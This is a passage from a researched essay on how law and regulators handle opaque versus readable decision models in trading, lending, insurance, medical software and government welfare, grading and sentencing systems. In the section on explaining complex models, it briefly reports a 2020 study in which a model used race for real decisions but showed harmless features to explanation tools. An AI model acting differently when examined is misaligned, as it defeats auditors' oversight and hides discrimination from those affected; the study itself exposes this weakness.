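Regulators responded to the crashes mainly by limiting what any trading program can do. Since 2011 an SEC rule has required brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. Knight was subject to this rule when it failed, and in 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million, the first penalty under the rule. American exchanges now also pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly.

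Since January 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, limit the price and size of orders, and have a *kill switch* that cancels all outstanding orders at once. American exchanges offer kill switches too. A kill switch works equally well whether a neural network or a written rule placed the orders, but it can't undo trades. When Knight stopped its servers, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

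The EU rules come closest to requiring transparency. A firm's compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work, and regulators can ask for a description of its strategies. A firm could probably meet both requirements by explaining what data its neural network uses, how it was trained and what limits apply to it, even if it couldn't explain why the network made any particular trade.

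In 2015 the CFTC proposed to let its staff inspect the source code of trading programs without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that their most valuable secrets might leak. The CFTC revised the plan in 2016 to require a vote of its commissioners before each inspection, and dropped it in 2020. With access to the code, staff could have read the strategies that programmers had written by hand. They would have learned much less about a strategy learned by a neural network, because it is stored in the network's weights and not in the code used to train it.

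In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive analytics, including the software that apps and advisers use to steer investors. Firms would have had to remove or neutralise any conflict of interest in which the software favoured the firm over the customer. They could have used black-box models only if they could still meet that duty, so the rule might have kept some opaque models away from ordinary investors. It didn't cover how hedge funds choose their trades. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

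None of these measures required firms to return to written strategies. The EU's AI Act doesn't either, since its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not trading. In 2026 a fund in New York or Paris can trade with a model that nobody can read, as long as its orders stay within the limits and someone can switch it off. The pressure to use readable models comes from clients who might withdraw their money and from managers who would have to explain the losses.

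## Lending, insurance and medical software: where the law asks for reasons

An American lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, whereas a fund that sells shares doesn't have to explain its decision to the buyer. The lender's duty dates from the 1970s, before neural networks were worth considering, so lending is a good test of whether law can hold back opaque methods before they spread.

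### Reasons for a refused loan

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, mainly to stop lenders discriminating against women. In 1976 it extended the Act to cover race and other characteristics and gave refused applicants a right to the reasons. Having to state its reasons makes it harder for a lender to hide a bad one, and an applicant who knows them can correct a mistake in her file.

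Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, so a lender can't simply say that an applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. According to the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and listing more than four probably won't help the applicant. But the lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

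These rules are easy to follow with a points-based scorecard. Suppose a lender requires 200 points. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | 20 | 40 | 20 |
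| Missed payments | 1 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Recent credit applications | 4 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Time at address | 8 years | 45 | 37 | −8 |
| **Total** | | **140** | **202** | **62** |

The lender refuses her and gives the three or four largest shortfalls as its reasons, starting with her use of her card limits. But even a transparent scorecard doesn't produce a single correct list of reasons, because the commentary also lets the lender compare her points with the average for all applicants. If those averages were 60 points for missed payments and 38 for card use, her shortfalls would be 25 and 23, and missed payments would come first.

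She also can't tell from the list how to get the loan. If the most anyone can score for card use is 55 points, paying off her cards would bring her total to 180, and the lender would still refuse her. She could work this out from the scorecard, but the law doesn't entitle her to see it.

### Fraud detection at the same banks

In the early 1990s, banks that used scorecards for lending began to use neural networks to detect card fraud. HNC, a Californian company, launched its Falcon system in 1992, and many large card issuers adopted it. Under Regulation B, a declined card payment generally isn't a refusal of credit, so a bank that blocks a suspicious purchase doesn't owe the customer a statement of reasons.

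This contrast suggests that the duty kept networks out of lending, but the two jobs differ in other ways, chiefly that networks improved fraud detection far more. Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly reported in 1994 that a network tested on a card issuer's accounts found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the existing rules, with a twentieth of the false alarms. Mellon Bank installed it. Hoadley told Breiman that in lending, one of Fair, Isaac's scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network.

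Fraud detection also has better data, because cardholders usually report a stolen card within weeks, much sooner than a lender learns whether a loan was a mistake. A fraud system has to assess each payment within seconds, and criminals change their methods too quickly for people to keep rewriting rules. Mistakes also do less harm, since a customer can usually clear up a blocked payment with a phone call, while a family refused a mortgage may lose the house they hoped to buy.

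The duty also didn't make networks impossible to use in lending. HNC's 1992 patent application described "reason codes", which listed the variables that had contributed most to a network's score. A lender could have tried to write its notices from similar codes. The law probably discouraged lenders from using networks mostly because networks offered them so little benefit. If networks had offered a tenfold improvement, lenders would have had a strong incentive to develop better reason codes or lobby to change the rules.

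### Extracting reasons from a complex model

Lenders that use complex models today usually rely on after-the-fact explanations for their notices. SHAP, a popular technique introduced in 2017, uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs.

Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 10% risk of default. Heavy card use alone raises the risk to 20%, a short credit history alone raises it to 12%, and the two together raise it to 40%. If the program adds card use first, card use accounts for 10 points and the short history for 20. If it adds the short history first, the history accounts for 2 points and card use for 28. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives card use (10 + 28)/2 = 19 points and history (20 + 2)/2 = 11, so the lender would list card use first.

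The averages add up to the full 30-point increase, but averaging is a convention, not a record of what the model did. Twenty facts can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so programs take shortcuts. They also need a way to represent an applicant without a given fact. Many substitute other people's values, which can create impossible cases such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history.

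Different techniques can therefore give different reasons for the same refusal. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular techniques often identified different inputs as most important, and that the people who used them had no principled way to choose between them. A dishonest lender could also exploit the artificial cases that explanation programs generate. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that used race to make decisions about real people but used harmless facts for the artificial cases, so the programs reported the harmless facts.

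Some companies restrict the network itself. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax began marketing networks in which each input can push the score in only one direction, so an extra missed payment can never help an applicant. This prevents absurd reasons but doesn't make the network's steps any easier to follow.

Poor explanations can damage trust even when the decisions are lawful. In 2019 customers complained that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator reviewed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the bank's customer service and said that a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust.

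### The consumer bureau's guidance, 2022 to 2025

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex to reveal them. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that a lender may therefore break the law just by using a model whose refusals it can't explain.

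A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with vague reasons, which many lenders copied from a sample form in Regulation B. The bureau said that lenders couldn't use the form's reasons if none of them was the real one. If a bank cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position is that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but it probably reduced the risk that a federal agency would punish them for giving poor ones. States can still act, and in July 2025 the student lender Earnest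 agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its automated lending, including complaints about its notices to refused applicants.

No American lender seems to have had to withdraw a model simply because it was opaque, although courts have stopped several opaque welfare systems.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also answer to supervisors who worry about losses from bad models. From 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks in joint guidance to have independent experts challenge each important model, including its theory and assumptions. Scorecards were easier to review in this way than neural networks, which gave banks another reason to be cautious about neural networks.

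The agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still says that risk rises with a model's complexity and that experts should challenge models. But it also says that evaluating the theory behind some models may be less practical than using interpretability measures or comparing them with other models. A bank can therefore validate an opaque model without being able to follow its steps.

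The new guidance also has less force, as it says supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of AI.

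The guidance doesn't cover simple written rules, because a rule-based process counts as a model only if it is based on a statistical, economic or financial theory. A bank that uses five lending rules might have little to validate, but it would have a great deal if it used a neural network instead. This gives banks some incentive to keep simple rules, even though nothing forbids neural networks.

### A €10 phone contract in Austria

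European law took longer to reach a similar position. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so the refusal was hard to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which EU data protection law requires. A later court asked what that information should include.

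In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't a concise or intelligible explanation. The court suggested that the company tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

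This suggestion works well even for an opaque model. To find out whether the woman with 140 points would have passed with lower card balances, a lender can redo the sum or, if it uses a neural network, run the network again with the lower balances. The answer holds for the network even if nobody knows how it reached either score, so it is more dependable than a list of contributions. But many different changes might reverse a refusal, and a company could report an unhelpful one, such as having opened an account ten years earlier.

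A company can no longer withhold an explanation simply by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. It has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling therefore weakens secrecy as a source of opacity, but it does not address methods that are opaque because they are complex.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People have this right when a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but it exempts fraud detection, much as Regulation B exempts declined payments.

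In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that technical standards and inspection bodies weren't ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the right to an explanation has applied on paper since August 2026, but the rules that classify a credit-scoring system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a refused borrower has a stronger claim under data protection law.

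### Insurance prices on file

American states regulate insurance prices more directly than anyone regulates credit scores. They generally require rates to be adequate but not excessive or unfairly discriminatory, and insurers have to file their rates with the state. In some states, including California, a car or home insurer can't use a new rate until the regulator approves it.

The standard method is a *generalized linear model*, a family that includes logistic regression. In car insurance it usually produces a table of multipliers. An insurer might start with a price of $600 and multiply it by 1.4 for a driver under 25, 0.9 for a safe car and 1.1 for a busy district, for a total of $832. If the regulator's actuary thinks 1.4 is too high, she can ask for the accident records behind it. Lowering it to 1.2 would reduce the price to $713. She couldn't question an ensemble of a thousand decision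 trees in this way, because it has no single multiplier for drivers under 25.

Rate review has therefore favoured simpler models, but it isn't the only reason insurers use them. British car insurers don't need approval for their prices, yet they adopted generalized linear models before most American insurers. A table of multipliers also fits easily into old computer systems. American insurers have used more complex models to detect fraud and sort claims, where they don't have to file a rate. Some also use complex models to find useful combinations of facts, which they then add to a filed table as ordinary multipliers.

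Regulators are loosening their reviews as they learn to examine other methods. In 2020 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an association of state regulators, published a guide to reviewing predictive models that dealt mainly with generalized linear models. It later added questions for tree-based models. An insurer that wants to use a tree-based model may still face a slow review, with different questions in each state. Since 2021, Colorado has required insurers to check whether their data and models discriminate unfairly, whatever type of model they use.

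### Software a doctor can check

In medicine, the law offers a reward for transparency. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and its maker may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms and test results.
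- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

MYCIN might well have qualified, because a doctor could type WHY and read the rule. The FDA's examples of software it wouldn't pursue include a program that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did.

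But the review condition doesn't require the software's steps to be readable. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the software needs, what general approach it takes, what data they built it on and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. The guidance lists machine learning among the possible approaches, so a neural network could qualify if it came with enough information. That is a generous reading of "independently review the basis", because a doctor who knows the network's inputs and test results still can't check how it reached its advice.

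The FDA is stricter about software meant for urgent decisions, because it thinks a doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review it. In guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency also warns about *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under pressure. A program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant can be exempt, but one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements can't.

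Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records company Epic without FDA review. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on more than 27,000 patients in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its AUC was 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model was a form of logistic regression, a method that can be inspected, but it was opaque because Epic kept the details secret. Publishing them would have helped outsiders examine the model sooner, but outsiders would still have needed to test it on patients to find out how badly it performed.

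The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version it replaced. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the new version more clearly permits software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), McDermott Will & Schulte expects more products to reach the market without review.

Makers of opaque software can also give up the exemption and apply for clearance. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them for medical images. The imaging devices could not have used the exemption even if their methods were transparent, because it excludes software that analyses medical images. American law has therefore made opaque medical software slower and more expensive to launch, but has not kept it off the market.

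### Simple models or targeted tests

Rudin's case for readable models would justify requiring them wherever they perform as well as opaque ones. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that such limits on complexity can leave both lenders and regulators worse off. It would let a lender use a complex model if a simple description of it satisfies the regulator.

They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a card in 2012. The lender used boosted trees with 518 variables to predict who would repay, and approved anyone with at least an 85% chance of doing so. The regulator wanted smaller differences between racial and ethnic groups but could see only a summary of the model:

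1. The regulator chooses five variables and fits a linear formula that predicts the lender's scores from them as closely as possible.
2. It sets the weight that each variable should have in that formula.
3. The lender adjusts its scores until the summary has those weights, and keeps whatever the summary doesn't capture.

A *general* summary uses the five variables that best predict repayment. A *targeted* one uses the five that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority, such as her average card limit. The results on held-out files were:

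| Lender's model | Approval gap between groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome, counted as 1 if the loan was repaid and 0 if it wasn't. Predicting the average chance for everyone would give an error of about 0.128. The targeted test almost closed the gap in approvals, and the model still predicted better than the simple model.

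In a second experiment, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. The model with a targeted summary had an error of 0.156 in a hypothetical recession, against 0.196 for the simple model that the lender would have chosen. In good times, the model with the summary had the larger error, 0.125 against 0.104. The lender would therefore give up some accuracy in good times for protection in a recession, and by its own weighting of the two would slightly prefer the simple model.

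Blattner and colleagues also prove that complex models with a targeted test beat simple ones if the disagreement between lender and regulator is easier to describe than the regulator's ideal model. This condition plausibly holds for approval gaps, which often depend on a few facts about people's access to credit.

However, the comparison used a linear formula with five variables, which is much cruder than Fair, Isaac's scorecard with 162 weights or the additive models that Caruana used for pneumonia. Those models might have closed much of the gap in accuracy and still let people inspect every part. Until someone tests them on the same files, the results are a good argument against requiring very simple models but a weak one against requiring readable ones.

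Targeted tests also find only the problems that a regulator thinks to look for. Nobody in the pneumonia project was looking for the asthma rule, and people found it only because they could read it. A regulator can reasonably rely on targeted tests for known dangers such as racial gaps, but needs some way to discover unknown ones, such as a readable model.

A targeted test wouldn't help the woman whom the lender refused, either. It might convince a regulator that the lender approves minorities and others at equal rates, but it wouldn't tell her that the lender turned her down because of her card balances.

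## Government algorithms withdrawn after legal or public challenge

Someone on welfare can't turn to another government the way a borrower refused by one bank can apply to another. Governments also have to respect constitutional and human rights that don't bind private lenders in the same way, and people have used those rights to challenge automated decisions in court. Some of the systems they challenged were opaque, although the one that harmed the most people used simple division. Officials rather than engineers usually decided to adopt these systems, to catch fraud, save money or keep standards consistent.

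### SyRI's secret indicators

From 2014, Dutch law let the government look for benefit and tax fraud with a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"). The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked:

1. Agencies supplied files on people in a chosen area, covering up to 17 kinds of data, such as their work, taxes, property and housing.
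2. A computer linked the files, with codes in place of names, and gave each person points for every suspicious sign, or *indicator*. Rarer indicators earned more points.
3. Analysts examined everyone whose points reached a cut-off and removed apparent mistakes.
4. The minister could keep the rest in a register for up to two years, as people worth investigating.

One indicator in SyRI might be that two people who claimed benefits at different addresses seemed to live together. The government used the system only in what it called problem districts. It didn't have to tell residents that it had scored them or put them in the register.

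Civil society groups sued in 2018. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Article 8 lets a government intrude on private life when necessary for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. The judges accepted that fraud was costly enough to justify action, but decided that the law had too few safeguards to balance fighting fraud fairly against protecting privacy.

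The main problem was that nobody outside the government could check the system. The groups suspected that it used deep learning. The State replied that it used "a simple decision tree" to compare existing records, but refused to disclose the tree or its indicators in case people changed their behaviour to avoid them. The judges therefore couldn't tell whether this description was accurate, whether the indicators were valid, or whether they singled out poor people and immigrants. People in the register could hardly defend themselves without knowing why they were there. The judges also objected that the law allowed the system to use almost every kind of personal data and that no independent body reviewed each project before it began.

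If the State's description was right, SyRI was a transparent method that officials had made opaque by keeping it secret. The ruling concerned that secrecy rather than the method's complexity, and the judges left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for it. They also declined to order the State to publish its models.

### Houston's teacher ratings

In 2011 Houston's school district began rating teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS estimates how much more or less a teacher's students improved on tests than the state average, then divides the result by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If the standard error is 1.5 points, a teacher whose students improved by 3.015 points less than average scores −2.01 and gets the lowest rating, "well below", while a shortfall of 2.985 points would give her −1.99 and the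 next rating up.

The teachers' expert said there was no meaningful difference between these two scores, but the difference could lead to a teacher losing her job. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in 2013–14 it removed a quarter of them.

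The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a public school that wants to dismiss a teacher with a protected contract must give reasons detailed enough for her to show any error. SAS kept its program secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The judge compared the case with one from 1982, in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests. The controllers couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals. Houston's teachers couldn't recalculate their scores either. The judge ruled in May 2017 that their claim could go to trial. He added that the proper remedy was to drop the policy and leave SAS's trade secrets alone.

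The method was complex as well as secret, which made the scores even harder to check. The district had told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would require paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. A teacher would therefore have needed every other teacher's data, as well as the program, to check her own score. Even the expert, who saw much more of the code than a teacher could, failed to reproduce the scores.

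The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that the ratings were irrational. He held that governments may use blunt tools that produce only marginal results, and the teachers' expert had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Because the surviving claim was that teachers couldn't check their scores, they didn't have to prove that any score was wrong.

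The district had already dropped the SAS contract in 2016, and the case never reached trial. In an October 2017 settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores that nobody had verified. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT.

### A secret score that the courts allowed

Ten months before the Houston ruling, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had let judges continue to use COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending with a secret formula. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after the police linked him to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the formula was secret.

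The court replied that he could check the information that went into the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it set conditions:

- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.
- The score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can safely live under supervision in the community.
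- The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence by themselves.
- The report containing the score must warn that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's own population, that studies have raised questions about racial bias, and that the tool needs regular updating.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Houston judge cited it as one in which the score did not determine the outcome. Houston's school district had also argued that its score was only one factor, but the judge found this hard to believe because the district had a target for removing teachers who scored badly.

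The distinction makes sense, but it gave Loomis little protection. He could confirm that COMPAS had his age and arrests right, but he couldn't find out how much each one added to his score. The conditions also require a judge who has seen a high-risk label to ignore it when deciding the length of a sentence, and a defendant has almost no way of knowing whether the judge did.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

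From 2017, Rotterdam officials used a model built with help from the consulting company Accenture to choose which of about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 500 boosted decision trees to turn 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, into a score between 0 and 1. It was too complex for anyone to follow, even with access to its file. Each year, investigators looked at roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores, some of whom had home visits.

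*Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes how Braun, Constantaras and colleagues tested the model for the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports after the city gave them the file. They made two copies of the data on real recipients, listing everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other, and scored both. The model flagged the women 1.25 times as often. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several facts at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man.

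These tests show what raised the score, but not whether the model was wrong about these groups, because the city withheld the results of its earlier investigations. The evidence about age is more damaging, because young people received higher scores based on very little data. Age affected the score more than any other input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880.

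The model was also not very accurate. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. The city's random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21% of recipients, so investigators might have found a breach in about 32% of the people the model selected. An AI ethicist who looked at the model's accuracy curve judged it more harshly, calling it "essentially random guessing". Even by the city's figure, most of the people Rotterdam investigated had probably done nothing wrong.

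Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their findings, though some accounts say the journalists forced it to stop. Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that government-backed auditors had complained that people couldn't find out whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to bias. The city says its own tests also found bias, which remained after it changed the inputs four times.

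The fraud model's 500 decision trees made its bias hard to measure, but anyone who read the list of inputs could have asked why it included a person's gender or a caseworker's opinion of their appearance. Publishing the list in 2017 would probably have started that argument four years earlier.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, used simple arithmetic rather than a learned model. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income over a longer period, usually a year. The scheme divided that income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

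Suppose a woman works for the first half of the tax year and earns $2,000 a fortnight. She then becomes a student, earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400. (These rates are simplified.)

| | What happened | What the scheme assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each of the first 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income in each of the last 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 |
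| Correct benefit in each of the last 13 | $500 | $200 |

Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. The scheme therefore assumes she earned $600 over the limit in every fortnight as a student, and that the government overpaid her by $300 each time. It sends her a bill for 13 × $300 = $3,900, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

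Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for six months and then went back to studying. Her uneven income was typical. Peter Whiteford, who studied the scheme for a royal commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that no more than a tenth of recipients with earnings had a stable income throughout the year.

Staff had previously checked such differences before claiming a debt. From November 2016, recipients had to check the differences themselves and send the evidence to the department, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. It collected about A$751 million, some through private debt collectors. The government later agreed to refund the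 money and pay another A$112 million.

The cause was an obvious error and a lack of legal authority, and officials had been warned about both. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that one department received legal advice in November 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Whiteford publicly criticised averaging in 2017. That year Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled repeatedly that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government carried on and didn't appeal, although an appeal might have produced a binding ruling. It admitted that such debts were unlawful only in November 2019, after Amato took it to court.

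The consequences for officials took even longer. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on the conduct of people the royal commission had referred to it.

### England's exam formula

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its A-levels, the exams that decide university places. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the year's grades broadly in line with earlier ones. Ofqual asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. In larger classes, it then ignored the predicted grades and worked out what share of a school's students should get each grade:

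share = (1 − r) × C + r × (C + q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The regulator predicted q from the earlier exam results of this year's students, and p from those of past students. The difference between q and p shows whether this year's group is stronger than past groups. The last term, r, is the proportion of students whose earlier results the regulator could find.

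Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry students got the top grade, q is 12%, p is 9% and r is 0.8. The share is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 13% = 12.4%, or about three students in a class of 25. The student the teacher ranked fourth would normally miss the top grade, however good she was. At a school where nobody had got the top grade, even the best student would struggle to get it.

Students in classes of five or fewer kept the grades their teachers had predicted, which were usually generous. Private schools have more of these small classes, and their share of top grades rose more than that of state schools.

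Ofqual published the results and the full formula on 13 August. About 39% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested, lawyers prepared challenges, and on 17 August the government let students take their teachers' predicted grade if it was higher. More than a third of grades were then A or A*, up from about a quarter the year before.

This failure came from a decision about fairness rather than from opacity. The formula kept national results steady, as the education secretary had asked, but it did so by limiting students' grades according to how earlier students at their school had done. Even a more accurate formula would have required a decision about whether that was fair.

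### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of SyRI and Rotterdam. It developed a model called Smart Check to select which welfare applications an investigator should examine, a job that caseworkers did by hand. The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a version of the additive model that Caruana had used for pneumonia, which has a readable curve for each input. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city fitted the curves to data from 3,400 past investigations and referred any applicant who scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

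The city decided that the model would be fair if the same share of each group faced a needless investigation. It first ran the model on old applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results:

| | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch applicants | 34.6% | 13.7% | 39.6% |
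| Non-Dutch applicants | 53.0% | 17.7% | 33.3% |

By the city's standard, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, who were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. But by the measure in the last column, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistakes. A model generally can't be equal on every such measure when groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, so the city had to choose one measure.

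The engineers then gave more weight to past cases in which Western applicants had needed investigation and non-Western applicants had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This removed most of the gap on the old applications.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that a caseworker reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. Both describe similar results. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. With so few applications, chance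 may explain part of these gaps.

One fault probably arose because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of recipients. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The model's readable curves didn't help much with this, because nationality and gender weren't among the inputs. The city could find the bias only by comparing the model's mistakes across groups, as it would have done with a neural network.

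The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 and later said he would have found such bias very difficult to justify. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. In 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

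### From launch to withdrawal

| System | Could outsiders follow it? | Time in use | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | No, secret | 6 years (2014–2020) | Too few legal safeguards, especially against secrecy |
| Houston ratings | No, secret and complex | About 5 years (2011–2016) | District dropped it during a lawsuit over unverifiable scores |
| Rotterdam | No, complex and unpublished | About 4 years (2017–2021) | Bias, and criticism from auditors |
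| Robodebt | Yes, once they knew about averaging | 4 years 4 months (2015–2019) | No legal authority |
| Exam grades | Yes, published | 4 days (August 2020) | Unfair to individual students |
| Smart Check | Yes, readable | A few months (2023) | Bias, and no gain over caseworkers |

The transparent methods include both the fastest withdrawals and one, Robodebt, that took as long as Rotterdam's. Readability doesn't explain very well why the exam grades were reversed so quickly. Hundreds of thousands of students got their grades on the same morning, and many could compare them with what their teachers had expected, so a neural network that produced the same grades would have caused the same protests. Amsterdam stopped quickly because it had set up a trial to look for bias and a politician acted on the result. People who received a Robodebt letter had to deal with it alone, and many had no old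 payslips to prove the government wrong.

Robodebt's readable method made its errors easier to find. A lawyer could tell that averaging was unlawful before the scheme had sent any letters, whereas the judges in The Hague never learned what SyRI's indicators were. Individual debts were also easier to contest. Amato needed only her own work history to show that her debt was wrong, while Houston's teachers would have needed everyone's data to check their scores. But Robodebt's officials didn't act on the legal advice they already had.

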